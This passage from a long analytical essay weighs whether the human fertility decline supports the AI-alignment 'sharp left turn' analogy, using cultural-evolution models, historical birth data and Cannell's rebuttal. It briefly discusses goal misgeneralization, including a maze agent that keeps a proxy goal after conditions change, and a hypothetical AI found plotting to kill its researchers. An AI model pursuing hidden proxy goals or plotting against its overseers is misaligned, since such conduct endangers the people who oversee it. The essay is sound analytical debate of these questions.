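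A hypothetical couple has sex about twice a week for 20 fertile years. Without contraception, they have a 20% chance of conceiving each month, so they take five months on average to conceive. Pregnancy and the infertile period after it take another 25 months. They therefore have a baby every 30 months, or eight in all. If three children in four survive, they raise six. The table compares them with couples who have the same sex life but use contraception.

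| | No contraception | Contraception prevents 95% of conceptions | Contraception prevents 99% of conceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of conceiving each month | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Average wait to conceive | 5 months | 100 months | 500 months |
| Average time per birth | 30 months | 125 months | 525 months |
| Births in 20 years | 8 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Surviving children | 6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Sexual desire and the amount of sex, roughly 2,000 times in 20 years, are the same in every column, but the number of surviving children falls from six to less than one. Preventing 95% of conceptions cuts births by only about three quarters, because couples without contraception spend most of their fertile years pregnant or recovering. Going from 95% to 99% cuts the remaining births by another three quarters, so a modest improvement in a method can reduce births by as large a proportion as its invention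 did.

Sexual desire gives the couple no reason to use contraception, so they must also want something else. Many long-standing human desires conflict with another pregnancy, such as the desire to avoid pain and exhaustion or to look after the children they already have. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, writes that all populations have probably tried to control their reproduction in some way. Contraception lets the couple do this without giving up sex, as many of their ancestors would have liked to.

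Rising costs can also change people's options, even when nothing new is invented. According to Colleran, a leading explanation of small families is that modern economies reward education, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. These parents may care about their children's success just as their ancestors did, but raising a successful child now costs more.

Colleran also notes that many evolutionary psychologists blame low fertility on a mismatch between old drives and new conditions, but have done almost no theoretical work on it. This is awkward for the AI argument, because Soares's example of condoms and Yudkowsky's example of contraception both rely on such a mismatch. There is also evidence that new options aren't enough to lower fertility. In sub-Saharan Africa, people who use contraception often have more children than people who don't. Couples can use it to space out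 a large family or to keep a family small, so its effect depends on how many children they want.

### Why people learn values that cost them children

The best-known theory of how people come to want fewer children is by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of modern cultural evolution theory. They developed it in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) and later in *Not by Genes Alone*. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, they argue that learning from others always carries a risk of learning something harmful, and that changed surroundings are therefore not the only reason people behave maladaptively.

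They illustrate this with the kayak. Someone left on an Arctic beach with driftwood and seal skins would almost certainly fail to build a good one, even after reading about kayaks. A young Aleut hunter could build one because earlier generations had already worked out the frame, the skins and the joints. He could test one or two changes but couldn't compare every possible design, so his best policy was to copy nearly everything, since copying takes little effort and on average is very beneficial.

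A person who copies nearly everything will also copy some mistakes. Boyd and Richerson compare copying to the ability to taste bitterness, which protects people from many poisonous plants, even though some poisons aren't bitter and some bitter plants are good food or medicine. The drawbacks of a much better detector would outweigh its benefits. Similarly, selection could make people more suspicious of what others tell them, but only by making them worse at learning useful things. Family life is an especially hard case because nobody can try several family sizes and compare the results.

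A gene that leaves its carriers with fewer children usually spreads less, but a belief can spread through teachers, friends and famous people who have no children. *Not by Genes Alone*, quoted in Robin Hanson's post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, explains falling fertility this way. Modern economies have prestigious jobs that require long training, and people who postpone marriage and children have an advantage in competing for them. Others then copy these successful people, including the habits that led them to have small families.

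People don't seem very careful about which habits of successful people they copy. Hanson also quotes a study in which participants were as likely to adopt an opinion on student activism from an expert on the Ming dynasty as from an expert on activism. If prestige carries over so easily from one field to another, a surgeon's skill could make her family size seem worth imitating. Richerson and Boyd also point to the Amish and Hutterites, who are fairly wealthy but have large families. They attribute the large families to customs that block the forms of cultural influence found in the rest of society.

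Family size may shrink even without the influence of prestige. Newson, Postmes and colleagues suggest in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (2006) that relatives encourage each other to have children slightly more than unrelated people do. As people move away for work and education, they hear less from relatives, and each generation comes to see a slightly smaller family as normal.

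To test the assumption about relatives, they asked 379 women to imagine an older woman advising a younger one, either her daughter or her friend, on whether to have a baby. Women who played the mother were more inclined to believe in the choice that served reproductive success, whether that meant having a baby soon or waiting. The result supports the assumption, but volunteers on a website who imagine giving advice may not behave as real mothers do. Colleran also warns that relatives' influence on fertility varies a great deal.

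### A model of a small-family norm

A simple model shows when a norm can spread even though it costs its followers children. Let *s* be the share of surviving children that people give up by following a small-family norm. Their children first learn the norm at home. For each child who does so, let *b* be the number of people outside the family who also adopt it. In a population of constant size, a rare norm then grows in each generation by a factor of

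(1 − s)(1 + b)

The norm spreads if this is more than 1. Suppose 1,000 people hold a norm with *s* = 0.2. They raise 800 children instead of the 1,000 needed to replace them. If *b* is 0.5, those 800 win over another 400 people, and the next generation has 1,200 followers. If *b* is only 0.2, they win over 160, and the total falls to 960.

The required *b* rises steeply with the cost. A norm that costs a tenth of surviving children needs a *b* above 0.11, one that costs half needs more than 1, and one that costs four fifths needs more than 4. Celibacy costs everything, so the formula gives it no chance at all. (It could still survive if outsiders joined directly, but the formula counts only recruits won by the followers' children.)

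Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*, reach the same condition with a more detailed model of couples. Couples have a fraction *f* fewer children if both partners accept the idea of contraception, and *f*/2 fewer if only one does. While the idea is rare, most people who accept it have a partner who doesn't, so they have *f*/2 fewer children. Other people of the same generation adopt the idea at a rate *h*. If parents pass on acceptance and rejection equally well, acceptance spreads when (1 − *f*/2)(1 + *h*) is more than 1. This is the simple formula with *s* = *f*/2 and *b* = *h*.

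Denton and colleagues then add education and conformity. Education makes people more likely to pick up the idea from others, by an amount γ once everyone is educated. Conformity, ψ, makes them reluctant to adopt anything unusual. The condition becomes

(1 − f/2)[1 + h(1 − ψ)(1 + γ)] > 1

For example, if *f* is 0.4 and *h* is 0.2, the left side is 0.96 without education or conformity, and the idea dies out. Education with γ = 0.5 raises the left side to 1.04, so the idea spreads. If people are also fairly conformist, with ψ = 0.5, the left side falls to 0.92 and the idea dies out again. Small changes in how people learn can therefore determine whether low fertility spreads, even if the idea reduces the number of children people have by the same amount.

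An earlier model explains where the advantage in copying might come from. In *Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size*, Ihara and Feldman (2004) assume that people with fewer children are more likely to reach influential positions, for example because they have more time and money. In the model, education affects how much children learn from such people instead of from their parents. Giving up children therefore helps produce *b* in the formula. They found that if education strongly affected whom children learned from, small families could spread even when people with few children were only slightly over-represented among those whom others copied.

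Sano and Takezawa (2025) challenge part of this theory. In their simulation of 1,000 people over 5,000 generations, a genetic tendency to copy adults other than one's parents could evolve. This tendency rose above one half only under rather extreme conditions, with a 50% chance in every generation that the useful trait would become harmful. They then fixed the tendency at levels that had evolved and tracked how far a harmful trait spread. The trait never became common if people copied it no more readily than a useful one, and a 5% advantage in being copied made little difference. When people were twice as likely to copy the harmful trait, it reached as much as 89% of the population.

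Learning from non-parents isn't enough to make a harmful trait spread, because non-parents can pass on the useful trait too. Suppose that children copy a non-parent 30% of the time, and that people with the useful trait have 10% more children. The frequency of a rare harmful trait then changes by a factor of about 0.7/1.1 + 0.3 = 0.94 per generation, so the trait declines. If children are twice as likely to copy a non-parent's harmful trait, the factor is about 0.7/1.1 + 0.6 = 1.24, and the trait spreads.

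So *b* has to measure how much better a small-family norm spreads than a large-family one. Denton and colleagues build in this advantage because they want to know how acceptance of contraception could evolve. In their model, people can pick up acceptance from their peers but not rejection, though in reality friends can also persuade each other to have another baby. Colleran makes the related criticism that most of these models assume high-status people have fewer children without explaining why they began to.

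There is some direct evidence that other people's education affects family size. In *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) studied 22 high-fertility communities in Poland. Families became smaller as average education in the community rose, a pattern that neither individual characteristics nor economic modernization predicted. We would expect this if less educated people were picking up norms from educated neighbours. The evidence isn't conclusive because, as Colleran later pointed out, average education can be a proxy for many other characteristics of a community.

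### How humans change their own conditions

A distribution shift often comes from outside, as when the climate changes or a new predator arrives, but organisms can also cause their own. Denton and colleagues give the examples of cyanobacteria, which release oxygen, and earthworms, which change soil chemistry. Biologists call this niche construction, and humans do it through culture.

The know-how that makes people better at getting what they want also creates situations in which getting it no longer leads to descendants. This happens partly because people look for the easiest way to satisfy their wants, and they want sweetness and sex more than calories and conception. A product that lets people have sex without conceiving will find customers, but few people will pay extra for a product because it improves their inclusive genetic fitness. Drives that evolved as proxies for fitness are therefore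 likely to fail first where people work hardest to satisfy them.

Know-how can also make the proxies for fitness work better. Kayaks let people who wanted meat feed their families in the Arctic, and medicine helps parents who love their children keep them alive. More know-how doesn't guarantee that behaviour will stop serving fitness. It gives people more options, and whether reproduction rises or falls depends on what those options are.

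More know-how also changes whom people learn from. A society with a lot to teach needs schools, and schools put children in front of adults who aren't their relatives. Students also spend longer in training, which delays childbearing. *The life history of learning* (Fogarty, Creanza and Feldman, 2019) models a practice, roughly like farming, that increases fertility and makes children learn more from people other than their parents. Such a practice would increase genetic fitness at first, but it would also make it easier for a norm that reduces fitness to spread later, because more of each child's beliefs would come from outside the family.

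Copying prestigious people may have stopped serving reproduction in much the same way. Colleran writes that wealth and status affected fitness for most of human history, so copying the most successful person in the village was usually a good way to raise more children. Once success came to mean a career that leaves little time for children, the same habit began to lead people to have fewer of them.

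### How suddenly behaviour could change

New options can change behaviour almost at once. A couple who already want sex without another pregnancy need little persuasion to use contraception once they can get it, and if the supply ran out, they might well go back to having large families. Such changes are hard to predict from earlier behaviour because people's wants haven't changed. When and how fast behaviour changes depends mostly on when somebody invents the new option and how quickly it becomes available.

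Learned values spread by imitation, which can be slow. A norm with *s* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 grows by 20% per generation while it is rare. If followers recruit at the same rate from a shrinking pool of outsiders, the norm takes about 35 generations, or nearly 900 years, to go from one person in 1,000 to half the population. Denton and colleagues show simulations that run for 330 or 500 generations, and in some of them acceptance of contraception hasn't increased even by the end. These simulations illustrate possible outcomes and don't date a real transition, but they show that a norm can spread despite natural selection against it and still take thousands of years to do so.

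The models are slow partly because people in them copy each other only once per generation. *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution* (2024) describes continuous copying. People with a trait convert others at a rate *p*<sub>S</sub>, people without it win converts back at a rate *p*<sub>0</sub>, and people die at a rate β. The trait spreads from a small start if *p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub> is greater than β, that is, if each follower wins over, on balance, more than one person in a lifetime. Newcomers start without the trait in this model, so the number of children its followers have doesn't affect its spread.

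Suppose people live for 50 years, so β is 0.02 per year, and each follower of a small-family norm wins over about one person every six years, with nobody converting back. The number of followers at first doubles about every five years, and it rises from one person in 1,000 to half the population in roughly 50 years, or two generations. Because the number can grow more than thirtyfold in one 25-year generation, the norm would hardly spread more slowly if followers had a fifth fewer children, even if children did learn the norm at home.

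Conformity can make the change look even more sudden. In the model by Denton and colleagues, it slows the spread of a new idea while most people reject it, then speeds it up once most people accept it. They quote an earlier description of fertility's "curious lags" and "sudden bursts of change". Education could rise for a long time with little effect on birth rates, and then birth rates could change quickly. Researchers could get some warning of a spreading norm, unlike a new invention, by finding the people who already hold it and asking them about it.

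Strictly speaking, only this kind of change is a change of values. The couple with contraception want the same things as their ancestors. A woman who has learned that two children make a proper family wants something that her great-grandmother may not have wanted, and she would still want it if contraception disappeared. She learned the norm through an evolved tendency to copy others, but that tendency doesn't settle what she ends up wanting. In another society, she might have learned to want eight children.

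The distinction weakens one use of the analogy with AI. In Soares's story, the apes who went on to invent condoms had the same wants as before but new options. Similarly, the maze agent described by Hubinger and colleagues went to red things both before and after the doors turned blue. In both cases, behaviour changed abruptly while the goals stayed the same. These are good examples of how new circumstances can reveal a hidden mismatch, but poor evidence that a mind's values change when it becomes more capable.

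New options and learned values probably often work together. Contraceptives may go unused until people consider them acceptable, and a small-family norm is easier to follow once a reliable method exists. But Colleran notes that older methods such as withdrawal were critical in many fertility declines, so modern contraceptives alone can't explain those declines.

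## When behaviour and fitness came apart, and how fast

Yudkowsky places the break between behaviour and genetic fitness in a fast burst of new technology long after farming began. Withdrawal, an ancient method of contraception, played a role in the fall of birth rates, which raises a question about that timing. Researchers can use birth records, family trees and studies of foragers (people who live by hunting and gathering) to check when births fell, how people prevented them, and how well behaviour served reproduction before the burst.

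### Family size before modern contraception

People were limiting their families long before the burst. *Understanding variation in human fertility* (Sear, Lawson and colleagues, 2016) cites contraception and abortion throughout recorded history as clear evidence that people sometimes wanted fewer children. Blanc (2023) writes in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* that the Bible condemns withdrawal as the sin of Onan, and that the Talmud and Muslim tradition also mention it. Casanova used condoms made of linen or animal gut, but they were expensive and not very common. Jacob Cannell writes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that humans have probably always known some method, though he gives no source.

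Some parents limited their families after birth instead. The anthropologists Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) describe evidence that parents in classical Europe abandoned children they couldn't afford. Richer families did it too, to limit the number of heirs. Some left secret identifying marks so they could reclaim the child if an older sibling died.

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala uses this history against Yudkowsky, arguing that family size has always depended on how much children help or burden their parents. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom they are an asset. On this view, selection gave people several desires, including for sex, having children and looking after the ones they have, and a way of weighing these that produces small families in some conditions and large ones in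 others. Sotala adds Robin Hanson's suggestion that rich modern societies are drifting back to forager habits. If Hanson is right, contraception helped people in farming cultures get around taboos on infanticide and return to something like the family size of their distant ancestors, without breaking the link between behaviour and fitness.

The evidence that foragers have smaller families than farmers is mixed. Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993) describe a survey by Campbell and Wood that found no significant difference in average fertility among foragers, small-scale gardeners and farmers. Kaplan and Lancaster cite a later comparison of related cultures, in which every 10% increase in dependence on agriculture was associated with about 0.2 more births per woman. On that estimate, a switch from pure foraging to pure farming would add about two births per woman.

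Even if the later estimate is right, forager women had many more births than most women have today. Sear and colleagues compare 70 "natural-fertility" populations, where couples don't aim to stop at a particular number of children, with 70 populations that control their fertility. Women average 6.1 children in the natural-fertility populations and 2.6 in the others. Among the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, women had a baby about every four years, or five or six births over a reproductive life of 20 to 24 years.

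The four-year gap was partly involuntary. Frequent breastfeeding makes ovulation less likely, so a mother who nurses for years will usually have widely spaced children whether she wants to or not. Kaplan and Lancaster note that, historically, high-status women who handed their babies to a wet-nurse gave birth almost every year, while the wet-nurses' own births were closer to four years apart.

Sotala's comparison works better for the number of children who grew up. Human numbers grew extremely slowly before farming, so the average woman can't have raised many more than two children to adulthood, about as many as a modern couple with two children. But foragers probably couldn't have raised many more. !Kung mothers had to carry small children and gathered food over long distances, and one analysis found that a gap of 48 months between births gave them the most surviving children, although other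 researchers have criticized that analysis. A couple in a rich country today could raise six or eight children and expect nearly all of them to survive.

Sotala may therefore be right that people still weigh the same things in the same way, but this doesn't show that the link between behaviour and fitness is intact. Weighing them that way may once have produced about as many surviving offspring as possible and may now produce only a small fraction of that number.

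Before the break, though, the match between behaviour and fitness may have been quite loose. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, births were further apart than the calculated best interval. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson, 2012) found that women had far fewer births than the estimated best number even in the sample's highest-mortality country, where almost one child in four died by the age of five. Most studies of hunter-gatherers and traditional farmers have reached the same conclusion. The exception is a study of the Dogon of Mali, where each additional child in the family raised the odds of a child's death by 26%.

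These estimates probably exaggerate the shortfall. Healthy, well-fed women tend to have more births and lose fewer children, so large families look less harmful to child survival than they would be for an average woman who tried to have one. Biologists see the same pattern in other species, but it reverses when they change the number of offspring experimentally, which nobody can do with humans. The safest reading is that people's behaviour served fitness fairly well before the break, but imperfectly, so a shortfall today is not necessarily new.

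Kaplan and Lancaster suggest that a smaller break between behaviour and fitness came earlier, when people first had wealth they could keep and pass on. Herding men seem to have married fewer wives than they could afford, so that each child would inherit more. Later, landed families in Europe concentrated their property on a few heirs and sent other children to monasteries and nunneries. Kaplan and Lancaster call the evidence suggestive, and these customs might have helped a lineage survive in the long run. But if their interpretation is right, people began to behave in ways that didn't maximise their genetic fitness thousands of years before the burst that Yudkowsky describes.

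### The fertility transition

France was the first country to move to small families, before its revolution and while it was still poor. Blanc measured the change using family trees that people had posted on geni.com. The full dataset covers 86 million people, of whom 370,242 were born, had their first child or died in France. To count the children in a family, Blanc needed trees that included siblings as well as direct ancestors, which left 31,553 people. Amateur family trees could easily be unrepresentative, but English trees from the same site gave almost exactly the same fertility figures as a large study of parish records.

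The French decline began around 1760. In less than 40 years the average fell to three and a half children per woman, while the average Englishwoman was having almost six. Better child survival can't explain this, because about half of French children still died before the age of five. If half died, three and a half births left fewer than two survivors, compared with almost three in England. (The French population went on growing slowly, so the real number of survivors was probably a little higher.)

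Blanc also gives a rough idea of how much small families reduced the number of French descendants. In 1750 France had about 25 million people and England 5.5 million. If France's population had since grown as fast as England's, there would now be more than 250 million French people, nearly four times the actual number.

For most of the rest of Europe, the standard source is the Princeton European Fertility Project, whose results Ansley Coale and Susan Watkins published in 1986. The project compared the births of married women with the number they would have had at the rates of the Hutterites, a North American religious community whose married women averaged almost 11 children. The index is

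*I*<sub>g</sub> = *B* / Σ *M*<sub>j</sub>*G*<sub>j</sub>

where *B* is the number of births to married women, *M*<sub>j</sub> is the number of married women in age group *j*, and *G*<sub>j</sub> is the Hutterite birth rate at that age. If a region's married women would have had 1,000 babies a year at Hutterite rates and actually had 700, the index is 0.7. Because the index allows for age and counts only married women, a region can't lower it just by having many young girls or spinsters.

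The project dated the start of a region's decline to a sustained fall of 10% in this index. Its census data began only in the 1830s, so it dated the decline in much of France only as "1830 and earlier". Elsewhere the change came later and within a fairly short period. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, report that overall fertility fell by 10% between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand.

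Economic development is a poor guide to which country's birth rate fell first. In 1750 the French were half as likely to be literate as the English, and their income per head did not reach England's 1750 level until 1850. During the Industrial Revolution, the English used much of their extra wealth to raise bigger families.

Culture better predicts the order in which fertility fell across regions. In *Fertility and Modernity*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2022) compared the linguistic distances between European regions with fertility from 1830 to 1970. Education, towns and low infant mortality were all associated with smaller families, but the decline also began earlier, and was larger at first, in places culturally closer to the French. Spolaore and Wacziarg conclude that people adopted new norms through social influence, and that cultural distance slowed their spread. Models of copying predict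 this pattern, but languages also follow trade routes and borders, which could have carried other influences.

A second wave of declines in birth rates was much larger. Kaplan and colleagues, citing the demographers John Bongaarts and Susan Watkins among others, report marked falls between 1965 and 1985 in most countries of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and in parts of sub-Saharan Africa. These countries had very different incomes and levels of schooling, yet their birth rates fell in the same 20 years. According to Sear and colleagues, some declines in Asia and Latin America were faster than demographers had expected, while some in sub-Saharan Africa unexpectedly stalled. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe a typical fall from more than four children per woman to about two. Some populations have gone well below two, and Taiwan had the lowest national rate in 2016, at 1.1.

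Fertility can also rise again. In the United States it fell from about 1880 until the mid-1930s, rose to a peak in the late 1950s, and was below replacement by the mid-1970s. The rise took little more than 20 years, which is far too short for genetic change to explain it.

### The pill came late

The contraceptive pill can't have caused the break between behaviour and fitness, because the break began two centuries before the pill existed. When American regulators approved the pill in 1960, French fertility had been low for well over a century, and American fertility had already gone through one long decline and a recovery.

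French couples seem to have relied mainly on withdrawal. In 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that people were cheating nature even in the villages, using "fatal secrets unknown to any animal but man". The method was ancient, so the change was in people's willingness to use it. Blanc attributes this largely to the Catholic Church's loss of influence. In 1791 the revolutionary state demanded an oath of allegiance from priests, and Blanc treats the share who refused as a sign of how religious a district still was. People from districts where a larger share of priests refused had larger families after 1760, but not before.

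In England, too, norms seem to have mattered more than contraceptive devices. In 1877 Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant were tried for publishing a pamphlet on birth control, and the trial gave the subject enormous publicity. Blanc cites research that found attitudes to family size changed after the trial, both in England and in other English-speaking countries.

Coale argued that fertility falls only when couples accept that they can choose how many children to have, see an advantage in having fewer, and know an effective way to limit births. Only the third condition depends on technology, and the technology need not be new.

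Modern contraception probably did help push fertility lower. Kaplan and colleagues think that efficient birth control let people put off having children while they studied, trained and looked for a suitable partner, and that many of them then ran out of time. Women in low-fertility countries say they want more children than they end up having, as Sear and colleagues point out, while nearly half of all pregnancies in Europe and the United States are unplanned. So very low fertility results partly from delay and bad luck, rather than from people's preferences alone.

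The French case therefore fits what Yudkowsky wrote about culture much better than what he wrote about contraception. Condoms, Soares's example, played little part in the first large fall in births.

### Do small families leave more descendants in the end?

Parents who have fewer children might still increase their genetic fitness if they give those children a better start and the children then have more descendants. The number of births can therefore be a poor measure of fitness, which also depends on whether the offspring reproduce.

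In poor conditions, extra births can indeed add few grandchildren. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, compared landowning and landless families in a pre-industrial population. Landowning women who had more births had more grandchildren, however many births they had. Among landless women, the gain began to tail off after about seven births, which is still about three times the number of children in a typical modern family.

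Modern couples who have few children could match the genetic fitness of those who have more only if each child had a very large reproductive advantage. A couple with two children can match a couple with four only if each of the two leaves twice as many descendants as each of the four. To match a couple with seven, they would need each child to leave three and a half times as many.

Kaplan's team looked for such an advantage in Albuquerque, New Mexico, through 7,107 short interviews with men between 1990 and 1993, and longer interviews with 1,325 of them. In an analysis published in 1995, the team found that the men with the most grandchildren were those with more than 12 children, while the most common number of children was two. Children from large families earned less but didn't have fewer children themselves. Few men have more than 12 children, so the exact peak may be unreliable, but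 it is far above two.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, criticize the New Mexican study for recruiting only men and for finding them opportunistically at service stations, though Kaplan and colleagues describe the sample as representative. Goodman and colleagues had much better data. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their biological descendants born by the end of 2009. Obstetric records and the 1930 census supplied information about the original group's parents.

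The parents had 3.2 children on average, and the people born at the hospital had 1.7. Smaller families helped children get ahead. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more. They also earned more and were much more likely to go to university. The benefits were largest in families that were already well off. Most of these benefits were still detectable, though weaker, among the parents' great-grandchildren.

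The same children had no lasting advantage in reproduction. To measure this, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, given that person's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied each estimate by the descendant's relatedness to the person born at the hospital, which is one half for a child, one quarter for a grandchild and so on. They then added up the results to estimate how often that person's genes would pass to new generations. For example, a granddaughter expected to have 1.6 more children would add 0.4 to the total.

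This score rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a person had, without peaking at a moderate family size or levelling off among people with the largest families. The number of children alone explained 71% of the variation in the score. After the researchers adjusted for social position and circumstances at birth, people who had grown up in families of seven or more scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than people from families of one or two. Children from the small families left slightly fewer descendants each, rather than three and a half times as many.

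Kaplan and Lancaster mention similar results from several other European and American datasets. Goodman and colleagues consider some of those samples unusual too, because they included American military personnel and German doctors, but the agreement between quite different groups is reassuring.

The Swedish study is limited to one generation from one part of a country with a generous welfare state. It counts only direct descendants, so it misses the help people give to nieces and nephews. Family wealth might also matter most in a famine or a war, and these families lived through a century of peace and growing prosperity. A catastrophe that killed most poor families and spared the rich would change the result. But nothing in the data suggests an advantage large enough for two children to leave more descendants than seven in ordinary times, and people can hardly be planning their families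 around a catastrophe that may not come for many generations.

### Wealth stopped turning into children

Before the transition, richer people generally had more children, a pattern Kaplan and Lancaster report throughout the available data on pre-industrial societies. In herding societies, a man with more cattle could pay for more wives. Rulers of early states kept harems of thousands of women. The advantage was smaller for ordinary landowners, but landowning women in the study by Gillespie and colleagues still had more births, surviving children and grandchildren than landless women.

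In 1986 Daniel Vining pointed out that high-status families in modern societies no longer used their resources to have more children. Liu and Lummaa note that his observation helped interest evolutionary biologists in the fertility transition. Kaplan and Lancaster say that the rich typically reduce their family size first. For a time richer people therefore have fewer children than poorer people, but the difference fades as poorer people follow.

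Education still made a large difference to how many children women had in the United States in 1990. Women aged 35 to 44 who had not finished high school had 2.77 children on average, compared with 1.43 for those with graduate degrees. In the Swedish data, boys from better-off homes grew up to have more children than boys from poor homes, mainly because fewer of them stayed childless. That advantage had disappeared a generation later.

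This reversal is better evidence of decoupling than a fall in a country's average birth rate, which can happen because times are hard or because children have become more expensive for everyone. Hardship isn't a plausible explanation when the people best able to raise children have no more of them than their neighbours.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the reversal by where people store their wealth. Nearly all of a forager's wealth is energy stored in the body, and a well-fed woman conceives more easily, so extra wealth leads to extra children without anyone planning it. Money in the bank has no such biological effect on conception. This explanation also fits their suspicion that behaviour first began to diverge from genetic fitness when people acquired herds and land.

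### How abrupt was it?

How fast the change was depends on what one compares it with. In the table, a generation is 25 years, and know-how doubles every 10 to 15 years, the rate Mesoudi cites for papers in a scientific field. That rate is too fast for the eighteenth century, so the last column is at best a rough upper limit for the early changes.

| Change | Calendar years | Generations | Doublings of know-how |
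|---|---|---|---|
| French births fall to 3.5 per woman, from about 1760 | under 40 | under 2 | up to 3 or 4 |
| First American decline, about 1880 to the mid-1930s | about 55 | about 2 | 4 to 6 |
| Low fertility spreads across Europe, 1830 to 1970 | 140 | 5 or 6 | 9 to 14 |
| Worldwide change so far, from about 1760 | about 265 | about 11 | 18 to 27 |

The change took enough years for people to notice and argue about it, and Moheau was complaining within 20 years of its start. It still took very few generations within each country, though not for humanity as a whole. Many grandmothers who had raised six children must have seen their granddaughters stop at two or three.

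National averages may even hide how suddenly individual families changed. Kaplan and Lancaster suggest that an apparently gradual fall in fertility may really be a growing share of people with very low fertility. Suppose every family has either six children or two, and the share with two rises steadily from none to all over 50 years. The national average then falls smoothly by 0.08 children a year and passes through four, though no family ever has four children.

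The change wasn't especially sudden compared with the growth of know-how. An observer who counted births each time know-how doubled would have had several chances to notice the American decline while it was happening. More importantly, births fell at very different levels of know-how. French births fell while France was poor and its economy was stagnating. English births stayed high through a century of steam engines, factories and railways before they fell. In the later twentieth century, births fell at nearly the same time in countries with very different amounts of schooling and industry.

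One version of the claim still holds. For most of human existence, people's behaviour served genetic fitness fairly well but not perfectly, and that link may have begun to weaken when people first had property to pass on. The large break began around 1760 and took only a generation or two in many of the countries it reached. The couples who began it limited births with methods thousands of years old, and having small families has not given them more descendants in later generations.

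Yudkowsky is therefore about right on how late and how fast the main break was, but advanced technology doesn't explain why it began. This history gives little support to Soares's stronger expectation that alignment with the original goal fails at the same time as abilities increase sharply. In England, abilities increased sharply about a century before the birth rate fell, and in France the birth rate fell before any such increase.

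## Whether humans are a failure by evolution's own measure

Couples who stop at two children leave fewer descendants than they could, yet more humans are alive now than ever before. Humans can therefore look like a failure or a success, depending on what one counts. Anyone who says that human behaviour has decoupled has to say what quantity it has decoupled from, and people in the AI debate disagree about this.

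### Counting gene copies

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell measures humans' evolutionary success by counting copies of human genes. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score above 10,000. This is plausible, since eight billion people outnumber an ape species of 200,000 by 40,000 to one.

In Cannell's comparison, natural selection corresponds to the AI industry, and gene copies correspond to whatever humans want from AI. Human extinction, the disaster people fear, would score zero on that measure. If human evolution had gone equally badly, intelligence would have led our ancestors to stop breeding and die out. Instead their numbers grew enormously, so Cannell calls human evolution a success for alignment. He accuses Soares of criticizing one detail of the design, that people don't think about fitness, while ignoring how well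 the design scored.

Cannell doesn't think it matters that many individuals fail. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with a commenter called TekhneMakre, he points out that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce. He also thinks a population can serve fitness well even if nearly every member pursues something else, because their different errors average out.

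Cannell's standard for success is low. One commenter on his post guessed that the future would reach about 1% of the highest possible score and called that a failure. Cannell replied that the richest people have perhaps $100 billion out of a conceivable $100 trillion, and nobody says they have failed at being rich. Besides, the usual warning is about extinction, not a low score. For example, the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods.

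But we can't tell from the number of copies of a gene why those copies exist. Another commenter on Cannell's post measured success by total body mass and found that only cattle beat humans, because humans breed them for food. Cattle genes are extremely successful, but we can't infer what cattle want from that success.

TekhneMakre similarly argues that humans built technology for all sorts of reasons, and that it made them powerful, so for a while there were more copies of their DNA. On this view, the way to learn what people want is to look at what they do when they have power to spare. Cannell objects to "for a while" because it assumes a future decline that nobody has observed. He is right, but population growth is still weak evidence about motives, since people who wanted only comfort and safety would also have invented better farming and medicine.

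### The missing ruins

Cannell also points out that archaeologists haven't found traces of intelligent species that stopped breeding, such as the ruins of elephant cities or signs of clever dinosaurs that suddenly vanished. He argues that such traces should exist if intelligence often led species to stop breeding.

Cannell himself raises a difficulty with this. People can only ask the question if their ancestors kept breeding, so they would find that their own species had survived even if nearly all intelligent species died out. He answers that this applies only to the observers' own species. Other intelligent species could have arisen and failed on the same planet, and humans could have dug up their remains.

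This answer works only if there were earlier intelligent species that could have failed. Suppose that half of all intelligent species breed themselves out of existence and always leave ruins. If five intelligent species had arisen before humans, the chance of finding no ruins would be one half to the fifth power, or about 3%. The absence of ruins would then be good evidence that intelligent species fail less than half the time. But if no intelligent species had arisen before humans, there would be no ruins however dangerous intelligence was.

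Probably no earlier species on Earth had humanlike intelligence. Any that avoided the trap should still be here or should have left even more conspicuous remains than those that failed, and nobody has found either kind of remains. The lack of ruins therefore mostly suggests that humanlike intelligence is rare on Earth. One of Cannell's commenters also suggests this, and raises the possibility that intelligent species usually stop being biological, so the transition happens only once.

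The human test has also not run for long, since the fertility transition began less than 300 years ago. A population of eight billion that shrank by a quarter every generation would still number a million after 31 generations, or nearly 800 years. Cannell reasonably says that critics can't use a future extinction as evidence, but today's large population doesn't rule one out.

To get around this, a commenter imagined researchers looking inside an AI and finding it plotting to kill them. The researchers would have strong evidence of a problem while they were still alive. The commenter argued that we have similar evidence about humans, because some people already say they would give up their biological bodies at the first opportunity. Cannell accepts observed mental states as evidence, but not forecasts based on them. These people are also a small and unusual group, so we may not be able to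 infer much about humanity from their plans.

### A share of the gene pool

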